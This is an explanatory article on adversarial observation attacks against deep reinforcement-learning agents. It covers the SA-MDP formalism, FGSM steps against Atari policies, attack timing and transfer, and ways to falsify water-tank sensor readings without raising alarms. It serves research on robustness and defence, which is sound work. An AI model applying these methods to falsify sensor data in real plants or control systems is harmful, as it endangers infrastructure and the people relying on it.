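# False Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Attacks on Trained Agents and the Limits of Integrity Checks

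## What does a reinforcement-learning agent observe, and where can an attacker change it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, steer robot arms and run pumps. These agents depend on outside data, such as camera images, sensor readings or prices, so an attacker who can change the data can change what an agent does without modifying the agent itself.

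An *observation attack* changes what a trained agent observes during use without changing the system's actual condition (the *true state*) at that moment. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, count three papers from 2017 among the first on the subject. Most experiments with learned agents since then have run in simulators. Researchers have also staged attacks on physical water plants, but those plants follow written control rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned agents.

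### A water tank as a decision problem

For example, a controller might have to keep the water level in a tank between 0.8 and 1.6 metres. The tank is two metres tall and has a base of one square metre. Users draw one litre of water per second, and a pump supplies two litres per second when it runs. Every ten seconds the controller reads the water level and switches the pump on or off.

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write it as five parts, $(S, A, R, p, \gamma)$:

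- $S$ is the set of states. For the tank, a state is a water level.
- $A$ is the set of actions: pump on, pump off.
- $p(s'|s,a)$ is the transition probability, the chance that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The tank obeys the volume balance that Adepu, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System*, use for a real plant: $h_{t+1} = h_t + \Delta t\,(Q_{in} - Q_{out})/A_{base}$, where $h$ is the level, $\Delta t$ the length of a step, $Q$ the flow in or out and $A_{base}$ the area of the base. With the pump on, the water rises one centimetre per step. With the pump off, it falls one centimetre.
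- $R$ is the reward. Here it is 0 for a step within the limits and −1 for a step outside them.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If users drew more water in the morning than at night, the water level alone would not be enough, and the state would also have to include the time of day.

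A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Training aims for a policy with a high *return*, the discounted sum of rewards $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. Suppose training has produced a policy that runs the tank's pump when the level is below 1.2 metres and stops it when the level is above.

Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in simulation with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and then let it control a real laboratory rig of two tanks, one draining into the other. The reward at each two-second step was minus the squared distance between the lower tank's level and a target. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.995, so a reward 200 steps ahead (nearly seven minutes) counted for about 37% of an immediate one. The researchers stress that a conventional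 controller would handle this rig well, and that they chose it because standard learning methods had trouble even here.

Larger water systems have the same structure but involve more numbers. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) simulates a town's water network in which the agent observes the tank levels, the pressures at pipe junctions, an estimate of demand and the time of day. The agent chooses which pumps to run, and its reward depends on how much of the demand it meets and on the risk of overflow. Over 20 simulated episodes, a deep Q-network (an agent that learns to estimate the return of each action) supplied the town more reliably than the fixed rules used for comparison.

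### Noise and hostility

None of these agents observes everything that matters. In another *Gym4ReaL* task, the agent that runs a dam receives the reservoir's level, the average of past demand and the season, but no measurement of inflow. The standard model for this is the *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations and, for each state, a fixed probability of each observation. A noisy gauge fits this model well. If its random errors are independent and typically two centimetres, the average of 25 readings of a still surface will typically be off by 0.4 centimetres.

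Averaging fails if an attacker reports the level eight centimetres too low at every step, because all the errors point the same way. Control engineers' usual remedy for lasting errors makes matters worse. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren feed their policy the running sum of past differences between target and measured level, so the policy keeps correcting until the measured level meets the target. This let their rig reach its targets even after they opened an extra drain. But robustness to such physical disturbances does not protect the controller from false measurements. With a gauge that reads eight centimetres low, the same mechanism would settle the water eight centimetres too high.

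Zhang, Chen and colleagues also point out that the fixed observation probabilities of a POMDP cannot describe a worst-case attacker. They show that if the attacker's rule never changed, one could treat it as part of the policy and analyse the result as an ordinary Markov decision process. But a worst-case attacker picks the rule that does most harm to the agent's policy, so the rule can change whenever the policy does. They therefore define a separate model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which the agent acts on an altered state while the environment's next state depends on the true one.

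If an attacker freezes the tank's reported level at 1.0 metres when the true level is also 1.0 metres, the policy runs the pump at every step, which is the right action for the level it receives. The water keeps rising, passing the upper limit after ten minutes and the rim after about seventeen. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a close parallel in two coupled tanks with a conventional model-based controller, where a false level reading for one tank, starting at 50 seconds, makes both overflow.

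### From the water to the network's input

A water-level reading changes form several times before it reaches the policy, and it can become false at each step. The table traces a level of 1.24 metres through these steps.

| Point on the path | Form of the reading | How it can become false |
|---|---|---|
| Water at the gauge | 1.24 metres | Someone holds the gauge's float down |
| Sensor | 3.10 volts on a scale of 0 to 5 | Someone shifts the zero point or swaps the unit |
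| Digitisation | 2539 on a scale of 0 to 4095 | Altered software in the device writes another number |
| Signing | The number, a time, a device name, and a code that only the device's secret key can produce | Someone who holds the key signs a false number |
| Network | The same message in transit | An intruder replaces, delays or repeats it |
| Preprocessing | 0.62 of the full height | Someone edits the conversion or the stored past readings |
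| Neural network | One input among several | Hostile code on the controller changes the input just before use |

An attacker could alter an observation where the system converts a sensor's signal into a physical quantity. In *Deep reinforcement learning for separation control in turbulent wind-tunnel flow* (2026), a calibration polynomial converts the sensor's voltage into the friction of air along a wall, and the agent uses the sign of the signal to determine whether the air is flowing forwards or backwards. A wrong coefficient in the polynomial could make a correct measurement indicate the opposite direction. Some systems also send readings without authentication. Adepu and colleagues found that the main protocol of their water testbed had no authentication by default, so anyone who reached the network could read and write the plant's data.

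Preprocessing can also make a false reading affect later observations. *Gym4ReaL* includes a currency-trading agent that observes the last 60 price changes, so a single false price affects its observations for about 60 steps. The effect lasts even longer in a running sum of errors. If a gauge adds eight centimetres of false error at each of 100 steps, the sum is off by eight metres and stays off after the gauge reads correctly again.

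In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that traditional attacks usually target the agent's internal state, and that altering what the environment supplies is more realistic. An experiment that edits the policy's input directly shows how the policy responds to false data, but not how hard it would be to get that data past the sensor, the signature check and the network.

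### Other attacks on the same loop

McMahan and colleagues divide each step into four exchanges: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the agent receives a reward. An observation attack replaces the observation $o$ with a false one, $o^\dagger$. The agent then draws its action from $\pi(o^\dagger)$, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state and that action.

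Several other attacks can look like false observations from outside. An attacker can poison training by corrupting the data the agent learns from. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (2023), the attacker edits stored sensor data so that the agent learns a bad policy from the start. An attacker can also alter the agent's rewards, which changes what it learns to pursue, or alter its actions, which leaves the policy's decision intact but changes the command on its way to the pump. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists altered actions as a separate class from false observations at decision time. Opponents within the environment, like the adversary in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), do harm through their own moves without tampering with any data.

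Real attackers may tamper with equipment and falsify sensor readings at the same time. *Attack Rules* (Umer and Jilani, 2021) describes a raw-water tank in a treatment testbed whose inlet valve should close when the water reaches a high mark. An attacker who only forces the valve open reveals the attack, because the operator sees the level rise. If the attacker also keeps the reported level between the low and high marks, the level display raises no alarm.

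### What a threat model has to state

A claim that an agent is safe, or that an attack succeeds, means little without a threat model, which lists the assumptions about what the attacker can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For observation attacks, it helps to split capability into reach, which is what data the attacker can change and for how long, and budget, which is how far the changed data can be from the truth.

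The most common *goal* in the literature is to make the agent's return as low as possible. McMahan and colleagues model this as an attacker who receives reward $-r$ whenever the agent receives $r$. They also allow an attacker who wants particular behaviour and scores a point each time the agent's action matches a chosen target policy. In the tank example, the attacker might want the pump to run all night, wasting electricity while the level stays within its limits. Such control can even improve the agent's play. Wu and colleagues report an experiment by Hussenot and colleagues in which altered images made a deep Q-network play the video game Space Invaders much better than it did on its own, close to the average of a stronger agent.

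Attackers also differ in *knowledge*. A white-box attacker knows the policy's internal parameters, and a black-box attacker does not. In the framework of McMahan and colleagues, an attacker who knows both the policy and the environment can calculate the best attack in advance, and one who knows neither can learn it by interacting with the same policy over many episodes. In both cases, the framework assumes that the attacker sees the true state during the attack, which is easy to satisfy in a simulator. In a plant, an attacker who has taken over only the level gauge still sees its true readings, but one who has only jammed the gauge may have to estimate the level from the flows.

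*Reach* varies widely between studies. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) simulates a cart with a wheel encoder, a motion sensor and a camera. Its encoder attack adds 0.5 to the reported position and speed and leaves the other sensors unchanged. In its hardest scenario, the attacker compromises all three sensors at some point. In the paper's attack model, an uncompromised sensor has a 1% chance of becoming compromised at each step, and a compromised one has a 99% chance of staying that way, so the average attack lasts 100 steps. A defence that relies on uncompromised sensors can use the motion sensor and camera during the encoder attack, but it may have none to use if all three are compromised at once.

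The *budget* is usually a limit on distance. Let the tank's observation hold three numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: level 0.62, inflow 0.50, outflow 0.25. The attacker reports 0.59, 0.54 and 0.25 instead, so the changes are −0.03, +0.04 and 0. One common measure takes the largest change to any one number:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| = 0.04.$$

The other takes the Euclidean length, as if the three changes were the sides of a box and one measured its diagonal:

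$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2 + 0^2} = 0.05.$$

These measures permit different attacks. A limit of 0.04 on the largest change lets the attacker change all three numbers by 0.04, for a Euclidean length of about 0.07. A limit of 0.05 on the Euclidean length rules that out but lets the attacker change the level alone by 0.05. The two measures can differ more for larger observations. Changing $n$ numbers by $\varepsilon$ each gives a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which is $84\varepsilon$ for a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels.

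A budget also depends on where along the path it is measured. The agent in *Autonomous Pressure Control in MuVacAS via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes the logarithm of a gas pressure, the logarithm of the desired pressure, and the current rate of gas injection. A shift of 0.04 in a base-ten logarithm changes the pressure by nearly 10%, whereas a shift of 0.04 in the tank is eight centimetres of water.

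Zhang, Chen and colleagues write the budget as a set $B(s)$ of permitted false states for each true state $s$, usually its close neighbours, such as readings within the sensor's margin of error. The physical attacks on the water testbed had no such limit. In one, Adepu and colleagues falsely reported a steady level of 80% while the tank drained to 35%, the level at which the plant counts it as empty. In another, they changed a reading from 48% to 40% and also raised the plant's set-point for "empty" to 40%. At that level the control rules open the inlet and stop the outflow, and according to the volume balance, the tank then overflowed. The error grew from eight percentage points to sixty because the reported level stayed constant while the water rose. If a budget had limited the error to eight points throughout, the reported level would have had to rise with the water, and the plant's ordinary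 rules would probably have stopped the filling.

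## How can a small change to one observation make a trained policy choose the wrong action?

An agent that acts on images can fail after a change that no one could see, whereas in the plant attacks anyone who looked into the tank could have seen that the reported level was wrong. Researchers first found this effect in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which produces such inputs with little computation. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) then applied the method to trained agents.

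### The fast gradient sign method, step by step

A classifier's test images come with correct labels, so an attacker knows which answer to push the network away from. An agent's observations have no such labels. Huang and colleagues get around this by assuming that the policy plays well and treating its preferred action as the correct label. For an agent that plays the video game Pong from screen images, an attack on one observation works like this:

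1. Feed the true observation $x$ to the policy and read off the probability of each action. Suppose the policy gives 73% to moving the paddle up and 27% to moving it down. "Up" becomes the label $y$.
2. Compute the loss $J$, a number that grows as the probability of the label falls. The usual choice is $J = -\log \pi(y|x)$, which is 0.31 here.
3. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$. Here the parameters stay fixed and the input changes.
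4. Raise each input with a positive gradient by the budget $\varepsilon$, and lower each input with a negative gradient by the same amount:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes a pixel that barely affects the loss by as much as one that affects it strongly. If the budget limits how much each pixel can change, and the loss is nearly linear in the pixel values, no other change within the budget raises the loss more.

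Attacking a deep Q-network takes an extra step because the network always chooses the action with the highest estimated return. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the estimates into probabilities when they compute the attack, but leave the agent unchanged.

### Many tiny changes, one large effect

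The agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments observe the last four frames of a game. Each frame has 84 by 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, which makes 28,224 numbers in total. To see how tiny changes add up, suppose that a much simpler policy multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

The paddle moves up if the score $g$ is positive and down if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05 and the current screen's score is 1.0, which corresponds to the 73% above.

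The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.001 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.001. Each pixel then takes 0.00005 off the score, and together they take off

$$28{,}224 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx 1.41.$$

The score falls from 1.0 to −0.41, the probability of "up" falls to 40%, and the paddle moves down. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

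Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With random signs, the score would typically move by only 0.0084, 168 times less. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with FGSM on a Pong agent. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm, and noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced the agent's game score. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels, in tests with budgets of 0.001 and 0.005.

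For a linear model, FGSM gives exactly the worst change within the budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.25 on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits altered by that much.

The water tank's policy is much harder to fool with tiny changes, because it has one input and one switching point, at 1.2 metres. If the attacker can shift the reported level by at most eight centimetres, the false reading changes the action only when the water is within eight centimetres of that point. The attacker could hold the water at about 1.28 metres, which is still within the limits. Other policies with few inputs can be more vulnerable, because a neural network's output can change steeply with a single input. Later experiments on simulated walking robots found large effects even though the observations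 contained no images.

### Four Atari games

Huang and colleagues describe their study as the first to use adversarial examples against a reinforcement-learning agent after training. A few weeks earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had reported in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that deep Q-networks are vulnerable to such inputs, but they aimed to corrupt what the agent learns during training. Kos and Song worked at the same time as Huang and colleagues, but independently.

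Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used the deep Q-network (DQN) and two algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies in all four games. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. Ordinary image formats store brightness in 256 steps, each about 0.004 wide, so rounding the altered image back to such a format would erase the change. To use a change this small, an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the last rounding, during preprocessing or at the network's input.

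The researchers also compared three ways to measure the budget: the largest change to any one pixel, the Euclidean length of the change, and the sum of the absolute changes. They set each budget to just allow a change of $\varepsilon$ to every pixel. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 28,224 inputs, the sum can reach about 28, which is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. The attacker concentrates the change on the pixels with the steepest gradients. At equal $\varepsilon$, the attack limited by the sum did the most damage.

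In one Pong frame, the pixels that FGSM altered formed a false ball below the real one. The DQN agent chose a good action for the true frame, but given the altered one, it missed the real ball and lost the point. FGSM contains no description of a ball, but the pixels that most affected the agent's choice happened to be where a ball would require a different move.

TRPO and A3C policies seemed to resist attacks better than DQN policies, most clearly in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders when the budget limited the largest change to any pixel. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) also found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games they tried, but Pong was an exception. They used a different attack, so the ranking may depend on the attack as well as the training algorithm.

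### Attacking at the right moment

Huang and colleagues altered every frame, although many frames hardly matter. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, one wrong move usually doesn't lose the point.

Kos and Song tested whether fewer changes would be enough. They first altered only every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, and this had little effect. They then altered frames only when the agent's estimate of its future return was above a threshold, since a high estimate suggests that the agent is about to score. This took about 120 changes per episode and did much more damage. In a third version, they altered every frame but computed a new change only every tenth frame, reusing it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new change for every frame and required less computation.

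Lin and colleagues chose their moments by how strongly the policy preferred one action to another:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s).$$

For the policy that gives 73% to "up" and 27% to "down", $c$ is 0.46. The attacker alters the observation only when $c$ reaches a chosen threshold. Lin and colleagues used a method by Carlini and Wagner, which is slower than FGSM, to search for a small change that would make the policy choose the action it rated lowest. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the return as much, on average, as attacking all of them.

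How many observations an attacker must falsify depends on the task. In Pong, one wrong move at a critical moment loses a point. In the water tank, the level changes by only one centimetre at each step. Suppose an attacker makes the pump run at every fourth step while the water is above the switching point. On the three steps in between, the policy receives the true level and stops the pump, so the water falls by three centimetres for every centimetre it rises. To raise the water to the limit, the attacker would have to falsify more than half the readings, and by much more than eight centimetres.

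### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents to a particular game screen, using a method they call an *enchanting attack*. They trained a separate network to predict future frames from the current frame and a series of actions. The attacker uses this network to test 2,000 random action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and samples new sequences that resemble those. After several rounds, the attacker alters the current observation to make the agent pick the first action in the best sequence. The attacker then plans again from the new state, in case the agent chose a different action.

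For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made future frames hard to predict. The researchers created each target by playing random actions from the same starting point, so they knew the agent could reach it. They counted an attack as successful if the final image was close enough to the target image. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent over dozens of steps, but it did not test whether the attacker could bring about a particular disaster.

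### Why a change computed for one policy works on another

The attacks described so far all use the victim's own network. An attacker without access to it can train another policy on the same task, compute the changes that fool that policy, and apply them to the victim's observations. Researchers call this *transfer*, and it often works.

Huang and colleagues tested two cases. In one, the attacker knew the victim's training algorithm and network design but not its random starting weights. In the other, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less, but changes computed with a different algorithm still significantly reduced the return in most games, especially when larger changes were allowed. When the limit applied to the sum of all changes, they were nearly as harmful in most cases as changes computed from the victim itself. The attacker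 had the same game simulator in both cases, whereas someone attacking a water plant would first need a good enough model of the plant.

It was not obvious that transfer would work between agents, because each agent collects its own training data as it plays. Two agents may therefore learn from quite different situations, while two classifiers often learn from the same images.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by the direction of the change. If networks trained on the same task learn roughly similar weights, a change that lines up with one network's weights will partly line up with another's. To test this, they gave two simpler models adversarial examples made for a deep network that reads handwritten digits. When the deep network and a nearly linear model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a model built to respond only near particular points,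 the figure was 54.3%. The researchers conclude that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer, but not all of it. This explanation fits Kos and Song's finding that a change computed for one frame kept working on the next nine.

Deep networks are not linear, however. Many consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an original image to its FGSM version crosses many of these pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image, but not the broader idea that the direction of a change matters, since neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes.

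A second explanation puts the cause in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

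$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \quad\text{(robust)}.$$

Some features help a network make correct predictions, but a small change to the input can flip them. People do not notice these features, but a network trained only for accuracy can learn to rely on them. If two networks learn the same fragile features, a change that flips those features will cause errors in both.

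To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a network mistook them for other classes, then trained new networks on the images with those wrong labels. To a person, the images would look mislabelled. Yet a new network correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs from ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, where the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes. Network designs that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from other networks.

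Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use fragile features, and that these did not transfer to other models. This suggests that fragile features explain transfer better than they explain adversarial examples in general. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that fragile features are related to robust ones, and uses this relationship to build transferable attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class.

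All of that evidence comes from image classifiers. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for shared weaknesses in agents. She computed a harmful direction from a single game state, then added the same change in that direction to every observation in another episode of the same game or a different one. She kept the change small enough that random noise of the same length did little harm. In the table, 0% means no loss of score, and 100% means the agent scored as badly as if it had always chosen the worst action. The elastic-net method concentrates the change on fewer pixels than the Carlini–Wagner method does.

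| Game under attack | Random noise | Direction from the same game, elastic-net | Direction from another game, elastic-net | Direction from another game, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 8% | 76% | 50% | 2% |
| Road Runner | 3% | 96% | 82% | 92% |
| James Bond | 4% | 61% | 91% | 30% |
| Crazy Climber | 5% | 98% | 99% | 4% |
| Time Pilot | 3% | 52% | 31% | 2% |
| Pong | 5% | 100% | 95% | 97% |

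Directions from other games did substantial harm in all six games when computed with the elastic-net method, but no more harm than random noise in three of the six when computed with the Carlini–Wagner method. Whether a harmful direction carries over between games therefore depends heavily on the method.

Korkmaz concludes that the games contain similar fragile features and that agents learn to rely on them. As evidence, she shows that the added change often pushed the agent towards one particular action. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the altered choices were the same action. This fits her explanation but is less direct evidence than the test by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained new networks on the fragile features and found that the features were useful. Another possible explanation is that the agents' networks process images in similar ways, so one direction could harm agents in several games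 even if the games have no useful features in common.

### How strong were the early attacks?

The 2017 experiments are dated. Huang and colleagues' networks had only two layers of image filters and one further layer of 256 units, and they took about two days to train. Later attacks have shown that the early methods often underestimated the possible damage.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) compared several attacks on the same agents with the same budgets. A DQN agent playing the game Qbert scored 9,402 on average without an attack and 7,380 under random noise. Huang and colleagues' attack reduced the score to 275, and a newer attack reduced it to 14. The newer attack first trains a second policy to score as badly as possible, then pushes the victim towards that policy's actions. In Pong, Huang and colleagues'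 attack already reduced the score to −20.6, so a newer attack could lower it only slightly further, to the minimum of −21.

The early ranking of training algorithms is also weak evidence that an agent will withstand an attack. PPO is closely related to TRPO, yet a PPO agent's score in Pong fell from 20.6 to −18.5 under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.001, a quarter of what the researchers used against their DQN agent in the same game.

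More computation does not always make an attack stronger. Under Huang and colleagues' attack, another Qbert agent scored an average of 193 when the attack used one gradient step and 412 when it used ten smaller steps. Each average comes from only five episodes. The difference may arise because the attack tries to move the policy away from its preferred action, and the action the policy takes instead may do little harm.

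The gap between attacks was much larger for simulated walking robots. A four-legged robot scored 5,861 without an attack. An attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which makes the policy's actions differ as much as possible from its normal ones, reduced the score to 1,648. The newer attack reduced it to −841 with the same budget. An agent's score under any one attack is therefore only an upper limit on its score under the strongest attack within that budget.

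## What is the worst an attacker can do over a whole episode?

Most of the attacks on Atari agents alter each observation separately to disturb the agent's next action as much as possible. But the greatest harm may take many steps to prepare. Suppose the water tank's attacker can shift the reported level by up to 45 centimetres, and the water stands at 1.2 metres. The next level will be 1.19 or 1.21 metres, depending on the pump. Both are well within the limits, so no single false reading reduces the agent's reward. But an attacker who looks ahead reports a level 45 centimetres too low at every step. The pump keeps running, the water passes the upper limit after 41 steps (nearly seven minutes), and the attacker can then hold it there.

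### The strongest attacker against a fixed policy

The SA-MDP that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 models this kind of worst case. It adds $B$ to an ordinary Markov decision process, giving $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$, where $B(s)$ is the set of false states the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The attacker picks a false state $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$ and the agent draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$, but the reward $R(s,a,s')$ and the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ still depend on the true state $s$.

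The attacker follows a rule $\nu$ that assigns one false state to each true state and doesn't change over time. The attacks of Huang, Kos, Lin and their colleagues fit this description because they compute each perturbation from the current observation and a network with fixed parameters.

The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect when it starts there. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the values $\tilde{V}$ under the strongest attacker satisfy

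$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big].$$

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The part in square brackets is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The two sums average this over the actions the agent might take and the states that might follow. The attacker picks the false state that minimizes this average. Because the next state's value accounts for the effects of all later attacks, the attacker accepts a harmless step now if it leads to a harmful one later.

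We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for the values, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeatedly using the result as the next guess. For the tank, we start with 0 at every level. After one round, only levels at the edge of the permitted range have a negative value, because the attacker can push the water over the limit from there in one step. Each further round spreads the negative values one centimetre further into the range, and after 41 rounds they reach 1.2 metres. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tank that is outside its limits at every step has a value of −100. The attack lowers the value at 1.2 metres from 0 to about −67.

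This procedure reaches the same answer from any starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, then for any given false state the expected reward for the next step is the same under both, and the discounted future differs by at most $10\gamma$. Taking the minimum over the same set of false states cannot widen that gap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next two guesses differ by at most 9.9, and after about 460 rounds they differ by at most 0.1. Such an operation is called a contraction, and a standard theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to exactly one solution.

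### Why the best policy may have to be random

The strongest attack depends on the policy, so a policy that is best without an attacker can be the worst choice with one. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on takes the agent from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

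Without an attacker, the best policy moves on from state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3. It earns 1 at every step, for a value of 100 in every state. The attacker can reduce this value to zero. In state 1, the attacker shows the agent state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3, the attacker shows it state 1, so the agent moves on and earns nothing.

A policy that flips a coin at each step earns a reward half the time. Its value is 50 with or without the attacker, because it ignores its observations. The table gives the values of several policies under the strongest attack.

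| Policy | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Value in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay nine times in ten, at random | 61 | 66 | 63 |

This example has eight deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action for the same observation. Six of them stay for some observations and move on for others, so the attacker can trigger whichever action earns nothing and hold their value to zero in every state. The other two always stay or always move on, and each does worse than flipping the coin in at least one state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. This example shows that the rule fails once an attacker controls the observations.

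Random policies do not fully solve the problem either, because no policy in this example is best in every state at once. To match "always stay" in states 2 and 3, a policy has to stay every time it is in one of them. If it sometimes moved on when shown state 1, the attacker would show it state 1 in states 2 and 3 and bring its value below 100. It must therefore stay whatever it sees, which earns nothing in state 1, where the coin earns 50.

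The best policy then depends on where the agent starts. If it always starts in state 1, flipping a coin averages 50 and always staying gets 0. If it is equally likely to start in any of the three states, always staying averages 66.7 and the coin still averages 50.

The example is extreme because the attacker can show any state, which makes the observations useless. With a smaller set $B(s)$, an observation still rules out some true states, and a good policy would use that information. The result also covers only stationary Markov policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone and follow the same rule at every step. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying policies that remember earlier observations, or using another definition of "best".

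### Attacking as a reinforcement-learning problem

The attacker's task is much simpler in structure than the agent's. If the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. The attacker observes the true state $s$, its "action" is the false state $\hat{s}$ that it shows, and its reward is $-r$ whenever the agent earns $r$. The chance of reaching $s'$ is

$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a).$$

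In the new problem, false states outside $B(s)$ carry a penalty so large that the best policy never uses them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this policy is the strongest attack on the original agent. Since the new problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, a strongest attack exists under the usual mathematical conditions, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. The agent has no such guarantee for its own policy, because it never sees the true state.

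Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested the idea on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. They computed the agent's best policy exactly, without a neural network. The attacker could only change the agent's observed position to one of the four neighbouring cells, yet it steered the agent into a trap over and over, so that the agent never reached the target. A policy that is correct in every cell can therefore fail badly when the reported position is off by one cell, even without the fragile image features that fool neural networks.

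To test whether memory would help, the researchers kept the same attacker's rule fixed and computed a policy that could use past observations, with eight internal memory states. This policy earned nearly the full reward. The result shows that memory helps against a known attack, but not how well it works against the worst one, because a new attacker could study the new policy.
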